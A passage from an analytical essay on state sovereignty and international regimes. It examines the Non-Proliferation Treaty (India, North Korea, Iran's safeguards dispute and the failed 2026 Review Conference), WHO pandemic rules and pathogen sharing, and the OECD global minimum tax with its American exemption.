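India's main nuclear worry in 1968 was China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. The NPT would have allowed China to keep its weapons while denying them to India. Indian diplomats looked for security guarantees from the other nuclear powers and got nothing they considered reliable. India refused to sign, and its officials later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

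In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries formed a group to tighten their export rules, and India found it hard to buy reactors and fuel for more than thirty years. In 2008, under American pressure, the group made an exception for India, which put its civilian reactors under safeguards and kept its military ones outside. India thus kept its nuclear weapons and gained access to much of the trade that Article IV promises to states that renounce them.

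However, Pakistan had also stayed out of the treaty and so had the same freedom. It tested nuclear weapons about two weeks after India's tests of May 1998. India gained a deterrent against China but then faced a nuclear-armed Pakistan.

### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in from 1992. Their samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect and, under a 1994 deal with the United States, froze its reactor programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced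 its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The safeguards worked as a warning system, since inspectors found the discrepancy within months. But the warning did not lead to an effective response, and the other members never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Japan and South Korea, which have kept their promises under Article II, now face the danger the treaty was supposed to reduce, and they rely mainly on their alliances with the United States for protection.

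### Iran and the lost inspections

Iran has had a safeguards agreement since 1974. An opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites there in 2002, and the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to accept extra inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left this deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to it. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, and in February 2021 it stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1.

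On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency reached a new agreement on inspections in Cairo in September, but Iran terminated it on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

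The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the first attacks began. This contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the agency associates with one bomb, though Iran would probably enrich it further before using it in a weapon. The agency no longer knows how much is left or where it is, nor does it know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant. Satellite pictures have shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. Since the February attacks, inspectors have entered only the Bushehr nuclear power station. They went in early June, and JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports a second visit in mid-September.

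The Board had put off reporting the 2025 finding to the Security Council in order to give Iran more time, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). It finally did so on 9 September 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 23 countries voted in favour, three voted against (China, Russia and Niger), and eight abstained. New sanctions are unlikely because China and Russia can veto them.

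In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador Najafi (2026) told the IAEA Board of Governors that Iran had not suspended its obligations but was "simply unable to perform them". The law of treaties excuses a state when events make a duty impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. Najafi added that the IAEA had left first and had never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of material. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) replied for France, Germany, Britain and the United States that, according to the agency, no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors away.

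Iran's argument is strongest for bombed buildings in a country still under threat of attack. It is weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks left undamaged, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2025 law, which suspended cooperation outright. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board can act without proof of diversion if the IAEA cannot verify that none has taken place.

The IAEA and Iran were still far from agreement on inspections in November. The IAEA suggested that inspectors return gradually (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand access to the attacked sites unless it condemned the attacks (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026).

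Some Iranian lawmakers want to leave the treaty. One of them, Ebrahim Rezaei, wrote in March that the NPT "has brought us no benefit", in a post quoted in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. He complained that it had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers. After the September vote, lawmakers submitted another bill. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* quotes a supporter who wanted to leave "so that we can manage our own affairs ourselves".

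Those who want Iran to leave the treaty have a point that membership did not protect it from attack in 2025. One attacker, the United States, is among the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, and the other, Israel, never joined. North Korea left, built nuclear weapons and has not suffered a similar attack, though its artillery could already devastate Seoul before it had them. But membership protects a country mainly by reassuring others that it is not building nuclear weapons, and Iran had weakened that reassurance well before 2025 by hiding sites and leaving inspectors' questions unanswered. Leaving would probably alarm its enemies further.

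### The 2026 Review Conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome, the third failure in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called this "disastrous for this regime", as quoted in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

A dispute over Iran was the immediate cause of the Review Conference's failure to reach consensus. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators cut a long passage on Iran's safeguards record and the attacks on its facilities to one disputed paragraph, which included the line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", but still could not agree. The American delegate said that Iran had held the other members "hostage". The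 Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to American insistence on naming Iran's programme, and also criticises all five nuclear-weapon states for refusing to compromise.

Even a consensus would not have satisfied the non-nuclear states on disarmament. The first draft included criticism of the modernisation and expansion of arsenals, a call for a successor to New START (the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in February 2026), and the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The fourth and final draft contained none of this, and references to North Korea had also been removed.

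After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the legal obligations remain in force. But she also told the nuclear-weapon states that if they neglected Article VI, they were wrong to assume other states would keep their side of the bargain.

### The four questions

A government's own laws cannot stop a neighbour from building a bomb, so most non-nuclear states had little control over this danger before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries with advanced industries, such as Sweden and India, could try to build their own deterrent, an option they would have to give up if they joined.

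The regime probably restored some control. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them in 2026. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, and inspectors then checked its account. The NPT was not the only cause, because the United States also protected allies that might have wanted a bomb and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop working on one. The regime limits sovereignty only slightly for a country with no nuclear industry and much more for Brazil or Iran. These limits have grown since 1970, though governments could decide whether to accept the biggest addition, the Additional Protocol.

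Members helped choose some of the treaty's rules. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty in 1967, and other governments then obtained stronger promises on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and they helped limit routine inspections to agreed points. But no government outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states could change which countries were allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

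The NPT has 191 members by the United Nations' count. They extended it indefinitely in 1995, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Many members are unhappy with how the five recognized nuclear powers have behaved. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Nearly all of those 122 have also stayed in the NPT, so they show little interest in recovering their own right to build a bomb and are instead asking the nuclear powers to accept the same limits.

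## Pandemic rules and the sharing of virus samples

In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. The virus rarely infected people, but it killed more than half of those known to have caught it, and it had killed more people in Indonesia than anywhere else. If it began to spread easily between people, few governments could hope to stop it at the border, and vaccine makers would need samples.

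Laboratories around the world had given flu samples to WHO's network for decades and asked for nothing in return. WHO's partner laboratories studied the viruses, prepared strains for vaccines and passed them to manufacturers. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected when she learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without consulting her government. In a pandemic, richer countries would have ordered such vaccines first, and Indonesia could not have afforded them. She claimed sovereignty over viruses found in Indonesia and wanted guaranteed access to vaccines in exchange for samples.

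Lawyers disagreed about Supari's claim. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognises a state's sovereign rights over its genetic resources, but its negotiators were mainly concerned with plants and animals worth conserving. Critics added that without samples, scientists might miss a dangerous mutation, which would have threatened Indonesians first. The objection was serious, but Supari was right about who would get the vaccines. When a different flu virus caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine supply. WHO eventually distributed 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, many of them after the worst had passed.

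Indonesia had little effective control over the danger, but it could legally withhold virus samples that vaccine-making countries needed. This gave it a better bargaining position than state C in the earlier example, which had nothing the other states needed.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

After four years of talks, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Under it, governments should promptly share with WHO's laboratory network flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and the laboratories should not seek patents on those viruses. Any company that wants the samples has to sign a contract with WHO.

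A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two of six commitments. It can donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it, or reserve that share for WHO at an affordable price. It can also donate antiviral drugs or reserve them at an affordable price. Finally, it can license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries, either on fair terms or free of royalties. WHO can negotiate a vaccine share between 5 and 20 per cent.

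Companies that use the network also make annual payments to WHO, which together equal half the network's running costs. These payments initially totaled about $28 million a year. Much of the money goes to improving laboratories and surveillance in developing countries.

The Framework binds companies through contracts with WHO and is not a treaty. Poor countries gain a claim on future vaccines, and no government has to accept inspectors or outside orders. The contracts came to promise WHO around 400 million doses, about five times what it distributed after the 2009 pandemic.

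There has been no flu pandemic since, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver, and their governments might not let them. In the spring of 2021, during a severe wave of Covid-19, India largely stopped exporting vaccines, including doses that WHO and its partners had ordered for poor countries. The Framework also covers only influenza, so it gave nobody a claim on Covid-19 vaccines. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

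### What the International Health Regulations require

WHO's members adopted the International Health Regulations in 1969 to deal with six diseases, including cholera and smallpox. A 2005 revision extended them to almost any event that could spread disease across borders, and they bind 196 states. The current text is in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024).

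Each state must build core capacities, such as the laboratories and trained staff it needs to detect an outbreak. It has five years to do so and can ask for extensions. When it finds that an event may be a "public health emergency of international concern", it must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO can also follow up on reports from other sources, and the state then has 24 hours to give an initial reply.

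WHO used this power at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 its staff noticed a public statement about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. WHO asked China for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January.

WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is an international emergency. He must consult the affected government but does not need its consent, even though a declaration can badly damage the country's trade and tourism. If he declares one, he issues temporary recommendations, which may include quarantine, vaccination requirements or refusing entry to travellers. The regulations define these as "non-binding advice".

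The International Health Regulations let states take stricter measures than WHO recommends. If a measure holds up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, the government has to explain it to WHO, which can ask it to reconsider. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. South Africa complained that other countries were punishing it for good science. A government that expects such treatment has a reason to delay its next report, and the regulations offer it no compensation. They include a procedure for settling disputes, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* (2024), no state had used it against another.

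### What changed in 2024

In January 2022 the United States and several other countries proposed amendments. As the Congressional Research Service explains, governments had been debating whether WHO had enough authority to investigate an outbreak when the affected state slowed it down, as China had. Poorer countries wanted the talks to cover money and access to vaccines as well. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, adopted a package by consensus on 1 June 2024. The main changes were:

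- The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm. It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies.
- Each state must name a national authority to coordinate how it carries out the regulations.
- WHO must work to remove barriers to "timely and equitable access" to vaccines, drugs and other health products in an emergency.
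- A new financial mechanism is meant to find and coordinate money for core capacities in developing countries.
- A committee of member states helps governments carry out the regulations but cannot punish them.

The gains for poorer countries were modest. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), from the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, welcomes the attention to equity but notes that WHO has limited authority to act on it. Governments promise to help each other only "subject to applicable law and available resources", and no country has to pay a fixed sum into the financial mechanism.

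The United States also got little of what it had first wanted. WHO can offer to help assess an outbreak on site, but the affected government can refuse. If the government refuses and the risk is serious enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have a legal right of access to declared sites.

### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments negotiated a separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, at the same time. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the World Health Assembly approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 countries abstaining, including Italy, Poland, Russia and Iran. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. The United States had left the talks in January.

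The text published by WHO (2025) protects sovereignty in two ways. Article 12 recognises states' sovereign right over their biological resources, close to what Indonesia claimed in 2006. Article 22 addresses the fear that WHO would run national policy. It gives WHO no authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a member's laws or policies, and specifically rules out orders to ban travellers, require vaccination or impose lockdowns.

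Many of the other duties are weak. Governments "shall consider" setting aside part of the vaccines they buy for countries in need, and "should avoid" unnecessarily large national stockpiles. The last major dispute was about sharing the technology to make vaccines and drugs. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), from the Geneva Graduate Institute, describes a split between countries that wanted sharing to be strictly voluntary and those that wanted stronger obligations. In the final text, transfer is "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken". Disputes between members go to arbitration only if both sides agree. A member can give a year's notice to leave once it has belonged for two years.

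The most concrete promise is an exchange of pathogens for medical products, which extends the idea behind the 2011 Framework. Governments would rapidly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, drugs and tests it was producing against the disease. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of its share at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these products according to health risk and need.

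This would give poor countries a claim on products for many more diseases than influenza. But the agreement leaves the definition of a "participating manufacturer" to an annex. If the main producers can get what they need without taking part, 20 per cent of the participants' output may not be much.

### The unfinished annex

Governments can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, which will contain the detailed rules for this exchange. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and got another year (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access and Benefit*, 2026). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. As of mid-November 2026, no government had signed or ratified it.

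Much of the disagreement concerns genetic sequences. In 2006 a vaccine maker needed a physical sample from Indonesia or a laboratory that had one. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine from a sequence that Chinese scientists had posted online. Anyone can copy a sequence, so a country that publishes one loses its main source of leverage.

According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, in July 2026 developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to pathogen sequences. Developing countries objected that WHO would then be unable to tell which companies owed benefits in return. The case for open access is that registration and contracts could slow research when days matter. Moderna's speed in developing its Covid-19 vaccine supports this, but so few of the early doses went to poor countries that their governments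 have good reason to want a contract first.

The negotiators also hadn't settled some basic definitions. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and whether to leave out influenza, which already has its own framework. He writes for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, but he found delegates from both sides fairly optimistic.

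Before the next round, in November, France's ambassador for global health, Anne-Claire Amprou, became co-chair alongside the Brazilian ambassador who was already leading the talks (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). After two weeks the negotiators claimed "significant progress" on both access and benefits and planned further rounds in January, February and March 2027 (AFP, in Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026)). They now aim to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

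### The American rejection

On 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, the United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. In *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy* (2025), Kennedy and Rubio called the amendments a threat to the country's sovereign right to make its own health policy. Kennedy's department (HHS) went further in its press release *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), claiming that WHO would be able to "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit".

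The legal text does not support this claim. The amended regulations still define WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice and recognise each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, had concluded a year earlier that WHO could not enforce the regulations and that declaring an emergency would not automatically restrict travel or impose quarantine. WHO can recommend quarantine and vaccination requirements, which may help explain the alarm, but governments are free to ignore those recommendations.

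The critics' argument about how the amendments become law is stronger. A new WHO treaty binds only states that ratify it, whereas amendments to the regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time. A government can therefore acquire new duties by doing nothing. In the United States, the executive can also propose and accept amendments without asking Congress. Moravcsik described this kind of shift in power towards the executive, and a citizen could reasonably object to it even if the new duties were light.

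However, a state that objects to amendments to the International Health Regulations can reject them, as the United States did. Italy also rejected them, according to 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*. The amendments took effect for most other countries in September 2025. The United States had helped write them, and in June 2024 its State Department said that they maintained "full respect for sovereignty of individual states". The United States rejected the same text after a change of administration.

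### The American withdrawal

President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health and Human Services Kennedy* presented it as an escape from the organisation's constraints. *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), from the CDC, the American public health agency, lists as reasons WHO's mishandling of Covid-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from the political influence of its members. WHO says that the United States left owing more than $133 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. An American official denied that the country had to pay before leaving (Shastri, *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*).

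These reasons are in tension. If WHO was too deferential to China in 2020, it needed more power over its members, but if it constrained the United States, it needed less. It would be hard to write a rule that let WHO investigate an outbreak in Wuhan against China's wishes but not one in Texas against Washington's.

The United States still needs to know about outbreaks abroad, so it has turned to agreements with individual governments. From late 2025 it sought access to pathogen samples as part of health-aid deals with African countries. Zimbabwe broke off its talks, partly because the proposed deal did not guarantee it access to vaccines or treatments developed from Zimbabwean samples. Indonesia had made the same complaint earlier, but Zimbabwe had to raise it alone with a country whose aid it needed.

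### Were the rules acceptable or merely weak?

Most states had already lost control over pandemics, though to varying degrees. New Zealand closed its border and kept Covid-19 largely out for well over a year, but it is a remote island and still relied on vaccines from abroad. The United States can develop its own vaccines and buy the first doses, so it has less to gain from a guaranteed supply than Indonesia does. But it cannot by itself detect an outbreak in another country.

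The regulations have restored some control by getting information to other countries sooner, though Wuhan and Omicron show how much still depends on the affected government and on how others respond. They limit sovereignty mostly through duties to report and prepare. The 2011 Framework offers poor countries more, while limiting sovereignty very little, if companies and their governments honour the contracts.

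Developing countries had more say in these rules than they had in TRIPS, because rich countries needed their samples. They won the 2011 contracts and the 20 per cent target, although the dispute over sequences could still make that target worth much less. The United States had a large say in the 2024 amendments but still rejected them. Most other states have accepted the amendments, but states have yet to decide whether to ratify the Pandemic Agreement.

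The Pandemic Agreement is weak because of the freedoms its members kept, above all the freedom to block vaccine exports. It only asks that emergency trade measures be "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary", and India could have described its 2021 export restrictions in much the same way. A firm promise not to block exports would have significantly limited the legal freedom of producing countries, but it would have given other countries far more control over whether their people got a vaccine. Article 22 did not weaken the agreement, because it denies WHO a power that WHO never had. It may have helped some governments defend the agreement at home, but it did not bring the United States back or win Italy's vote.

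## The global minimum tax

Countries that make vaccines could benefit from their freedom to block exports, but many governments were benefiting less and less from their freedom to set a corporate tax rate, because the largest companies could report their profits in another country. These governments still had the legal right to tax the profits but were losing the practical ability to do it, so corporate tax fits the new-sovereignty argument unusually well.

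### How profits move

Suppose a software company earns a profit of 200 from its German customers. Germany taxes corporate profits at about 30 per cent, so the company should owe 60. But it has transferred the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a country with a 5 per cent rate, and its German subsidiary pays 100 a year for the use of those rights. Germany now taxes only the other 100 and collects 30. The low-tax country collects 5, and the company saves 25.

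This is profit shifting. German officials can object that the fee is too high, but they have no market price to compare it with because nobody else sells the rights to that software.

The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimated that multinational companies shifted about $1 trillion in profits to tax havens in 2022. That was 35 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries, and it cost governments nearly a tenth of their corporate tax revenue. Nobody can observe profit shifting directly. Researchers typically look for foreign-owned companies in tax havens that report far more profit per worker than local ones, and treat the excess as shifted, though some of it may be real profit earned there. The economists Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson have shown that American data counted some foreign income twice, which inflated several earlier estimates.

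More recent figures are inconclusive. According to KPMG's *OECD corporate tax statistics 2026* (2026), the mismatch between where companies report profits and where they have staff and assets has grown slightly but remains below earlier peaks.

Governments also cut their corporate tax rates to compete for companies. The worldwide average fell from 49 per cent in 1985 to 24 per cent in 2018, but corporate tax revenue in rich countries held up fairly well as a share of national income, partly because profits grew. This lends some support to Krasner's suspicion that people exaggerate how much control states have lost. Governments could still tax companies, but they had much less control over the most mobile profits.

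### How the 15 per cent minimum works

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs tax negotiations in a wider group called the Inclusive Framework. In 2021 this group approved model rules that governments can copy into their own laws. OECD's *The Pillar Two Rules in a Nutshell* sets out the calculation, which has four main steps:

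1. Check whether the company is covered. It must operate in more than one country and, under OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021), have had revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years. Government bodies, non-profit organisations and pension funds are exempt.
2. Work out its effective tax rate in each country, which is the tax it pays there divided by its profit there. High taxes in one country cannot make up for low taxes in another.
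3. If the rate is below 15 per cent, charge the difference as a top-up tax.
4. Decide who collects it. The host state, where the company reports the profit, can go first. If it does not act, the parent company's home state can collect the tax. If that state does not act either, other states where the company operates can share it in proportion to the company's staff and tangible assets there.

The software subsidiary has a profit of 100 and pays 5, so its effective rate is 5 per cent and the top-up is 10.

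| | Low-tax host collects | Other states collect | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No minimum tax** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Minimum tax, host adds no top-up** | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Minimum tax, host adds its own top-up** | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Moving the profit out of Germany still saves the company 15, down from 25. If the low-tax country collects the top-up, Germany gets none of it and gains only if the smaller saving leads the company to leave more of its profit in Germany.

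Companies can also deduct a percentage of their payroll and tangible assets in a country before they calculate the top-up. A subsidiary that owns software rights and employs nobody has nothing to deduct. A factory with the same profit of 100, also taxed at 5 per cent, might have a deduction of 20. Its top-up is 10 per cent of 80, or 8, so it pays 13 in all. The deduction shrinks over the first ten years, but countries can still use low taxes to attract factories and offices.

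### What a low-tax state can still decide

Before the minimum tax, a country that raised its rate from 5 to 15 per cent risked losing a company to another country that still charged 5. Now the company pays 15 per cent in either place (leaving the deduction aside), so the country can collect the extra 10 percentage points without driving the company away. If it doesn't, other governments collect the money instead. Fair Tax Mark's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* gives this as the reason dozens of countries quickly introduced their own top-up taxes. They included the Bahamas, which has no general corporate income tax.

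The rules do not forbid a low rate. Members of the Inclusive Framework do not have to adopt the minimum tax, but they agree to accept other members' use of it. Unlike the treaty in the two-state example, these rules need no penalties, because a state that keeps its taxes low mostly loses revenue.

A low-tax state has therefore kept its legal freedom but lost much of the benefit it got from it. Staying out would not have prevented this, because other states can charge the top-up on profits reported in countries that never joined. This fits Gruber's concept of go-it-alone power. If the state's main attraction was a rate near zero, it has lost control over its own economic strategy, and the new revenue at best compensates for that loss.

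Ireland is in a better position. Its 12.5 per cent rate helped it attract companies such as Apple, and it refused to join a preliminary deal in July 2021. It accepted in October after negotiators changed "at least 15 per cent" to "15 per cent", and it kept the lower rate for smaller companies. Its rate had been only 2.5 points below the new minimum, while countries with no corporate tax lost a 12.5-point advantage over Ireland. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that the finance ministry expects top-up taxes of about €2 billion in 2026, €5 billion in 2027, when some companies will pay for two tax periods, and €3 billion a year after that. If the companies stay, Ireland will have more money for whatever its voters want and no less employment, which looks like a gain in effective control. This is still an odd result for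 a tax meant to stop profit shifting, because some of the new revenue comes from profits that companies earned elsewhere.

### The countries that stayed out in 2021

In October 2021, 137 members of the Inclusive Framework accepted the deal, while Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not. The four governments' public objections mostly concerned one of the deal's two parts, which has never taken effect. That part would have let countries tax a share of the profits that about a hundred very large companies made from local customers, even if the companies had no local office. In return, governments would have given up their own taxes on digital services.

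Nigerian officials complained that the revenue thresholds would exclude most of the foreign companies active in Nigeria, and they did not want an international panel to make binding decisions in tax disputes. Kenya did not want to abandon the digital services tax it had just introduced, and Pakistan also wanted to remain free to tax foreign digital companies. Sri Lanka explained its decision much less fully. The minimum tax also had critics, and African tax officials had asked for a rate of at least 20 per cent. Most African countries already had corporate tax rates well above 15 per cent, so they could expect few top-ups unless they had granted a company special tax breaks.

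Kenya and Nigeria have since enacted a 15 per cent minimum tax on large multinationals. They had good reason to, because another state could otherwise have taxed the profits they taxed lightly. Their decisions show that the rules work as designed, but both governments may still dislike the deal they rejected.

About 55 jurisdictions apply the minimum tax in some form, including most of the EU, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Retail Banker International notes that India and China have not followed through. Swiss voters approved the tax by a large majority in a 2023 referendum, so there is direct evidence of public agreement in at least Switzerland.

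### The American exemption

On 20 January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD global tax deal had "no force or effect in the United States" unless Congress adopted it. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (2025), claimed to recapture American "sovereignty and economic competitiveness". He also told the Treasury to propose measures against countries whose taxes reached beyond their borders or fell disproportionately on American companies.

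The United States had no legal obligation to escape, because Congress had never adopted the deal. Trump had a stronger argument about the taxes other governments could collect. Suppose an American company pays 12 per cent on its American profits because Congress has given it a tax credit for research. Once a temporary exemption ended, other states where the company operated could have collected the missing 3 per cent, even though it earned the profit in the United States. The United States would have lost some sovereignty without agreeing to it. The complaint is much weaker against a top-up tax collected by the host state, since Ireland, for example, is entitled to tax profits that Apple reports there.

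Republicans in Congress drafted retaliatory taxes aimed at countries that had adopted the tax of last resort, which other states share. Faced with this threat, the G7 governments agreed in June 2025 to exempt American companies (Sarson 2026, *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*). Congress then dropped the measures. The Inclusive Framework, which by then had 147 members, turned the agreement into a "side-by-side" system in January 2026.

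Under the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), a company from a qualifying country can choose to be exempt from the top-up taxes collected by parent states and by other states. To qualify, the country must have its own minimum taxes on domestic and foreign profits. It must still let host states collect their top-ups from its companies, and those states must treat all multinationals alike. The United States was the only country that qualified in January, according to DLA Piper (2026). Others can apply in 2027 or 2028, and the Inclusive Framework is due to finish reviewing the system by 2029.

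The United States has taxed its companies' foreign profits since 2018. The minimum rate was roughly 10 per cent at first, according to the Bangkok Post's *Trump effectively pulls US out of global corporate tax deal*, and has been somewhat higher since 2026. But the United States combines profits from different countries when it calculates the tax. A company that pays nothing on 100 of profit in a tax haven and 28 on another 100 elsewhere has an average rate of 14 per cent, so it may owe little or no extra tax at home. Under the international rules, it would owe 15 on the profit in the haven.

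The exemption also weakens the pressure on low-tax states. If the software company in the example is American and the host adds no top-up, other governments can no longer collect the missing 10. A host that wants American investment has more reason to repeal its top-up tax, although it would have to repeal it for all companies. Sarson lists this as one way the system could still unravel. *OECD collapse will lock in countries' tax losses to US firms*, by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, attributes just under a third of all countries' losses from corporate tax abuse to American multinationals. The group has a strong position on the issue, but even a much smaller share would leave a large gap in the minimum tax's coverage.

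In the two-state example, state A was home to the leading firms and wanted compensation for accepting strict rules. The United States instead won an exemption for its companies from most of the rules by threatening to make the rules costly for everyone else. Other governments kept the part they needed most, the right to tax profits reported on their own territory.

The January package loosened the minimum for other companies as well. A company can now count certain tax incentives as tax paid, provided they depend on its spending or production in the country. The usual limit is 5.5 per cent of its payroll or depreciation there, whichever is higher. Because of this limit, the rule is much more useful to a factory than to a subsidiary with no staff, but it will still let many companies pay less than 15 per cent.

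### What the tax has raised

The OECD estimates that the tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in 2024, its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of the world's corporate tax revenue (Reuters, carried by WDEZ). The underlying study, *MNE responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it, before and after the tax began. Effective tax rates rose for the companies that had to pay, with no clear sign that they cut investment or jobs.

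The comparison is sensible, but companies near the threshold are far smaller than Apple or Microsoft, which have more to gain from profit shifting and more lawyers to arrange it. One year is also too short to judge investment, since companies plan factories well in advance.

The sum fell short of the $155 billion to $192 billion a year that the OECD had forecast. Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, argues that the costs are very high for such modest revenue. The complaint is reasonable, since companies have to calculate an effective rate for every country where they operate. The January package includes a simpler calculation. But 2024 revenue is a poor guide to what the tax can raise, because several low-tax countries introduced their top-ups only in 2025.

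Payments under the minimum tax can be concentrated in a few companies. The consultancy Deloitte calculated that the 50 largest listed Swiss groups would pay about CHF564 million in top-up taxes at home and abroad for 2025, and that two companies accounted for three-quarters of it. The estimate excludes the Swiss subsidiaries of foreign companies. Swissinfo's *Swiss tax revenues get bump from OECD minimum tax rate* (2026) reports that experts doubt the government will get the CHF1.5 billion to CHF3.5 billion it had hoped for, partly because of the American exemption.

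OECD (2026) estimates that in the long run the minimum tax, with the American exemption in place, will raise corporate tax revenue by 3.2 to 5.4 per cent a year and reduce profit shifting by 22.6 to 44.6 per cent. The estimates come from a model that compares the present rules with a world in which no country has them. Even at the top of the range, more than half of profit shifting would continue.

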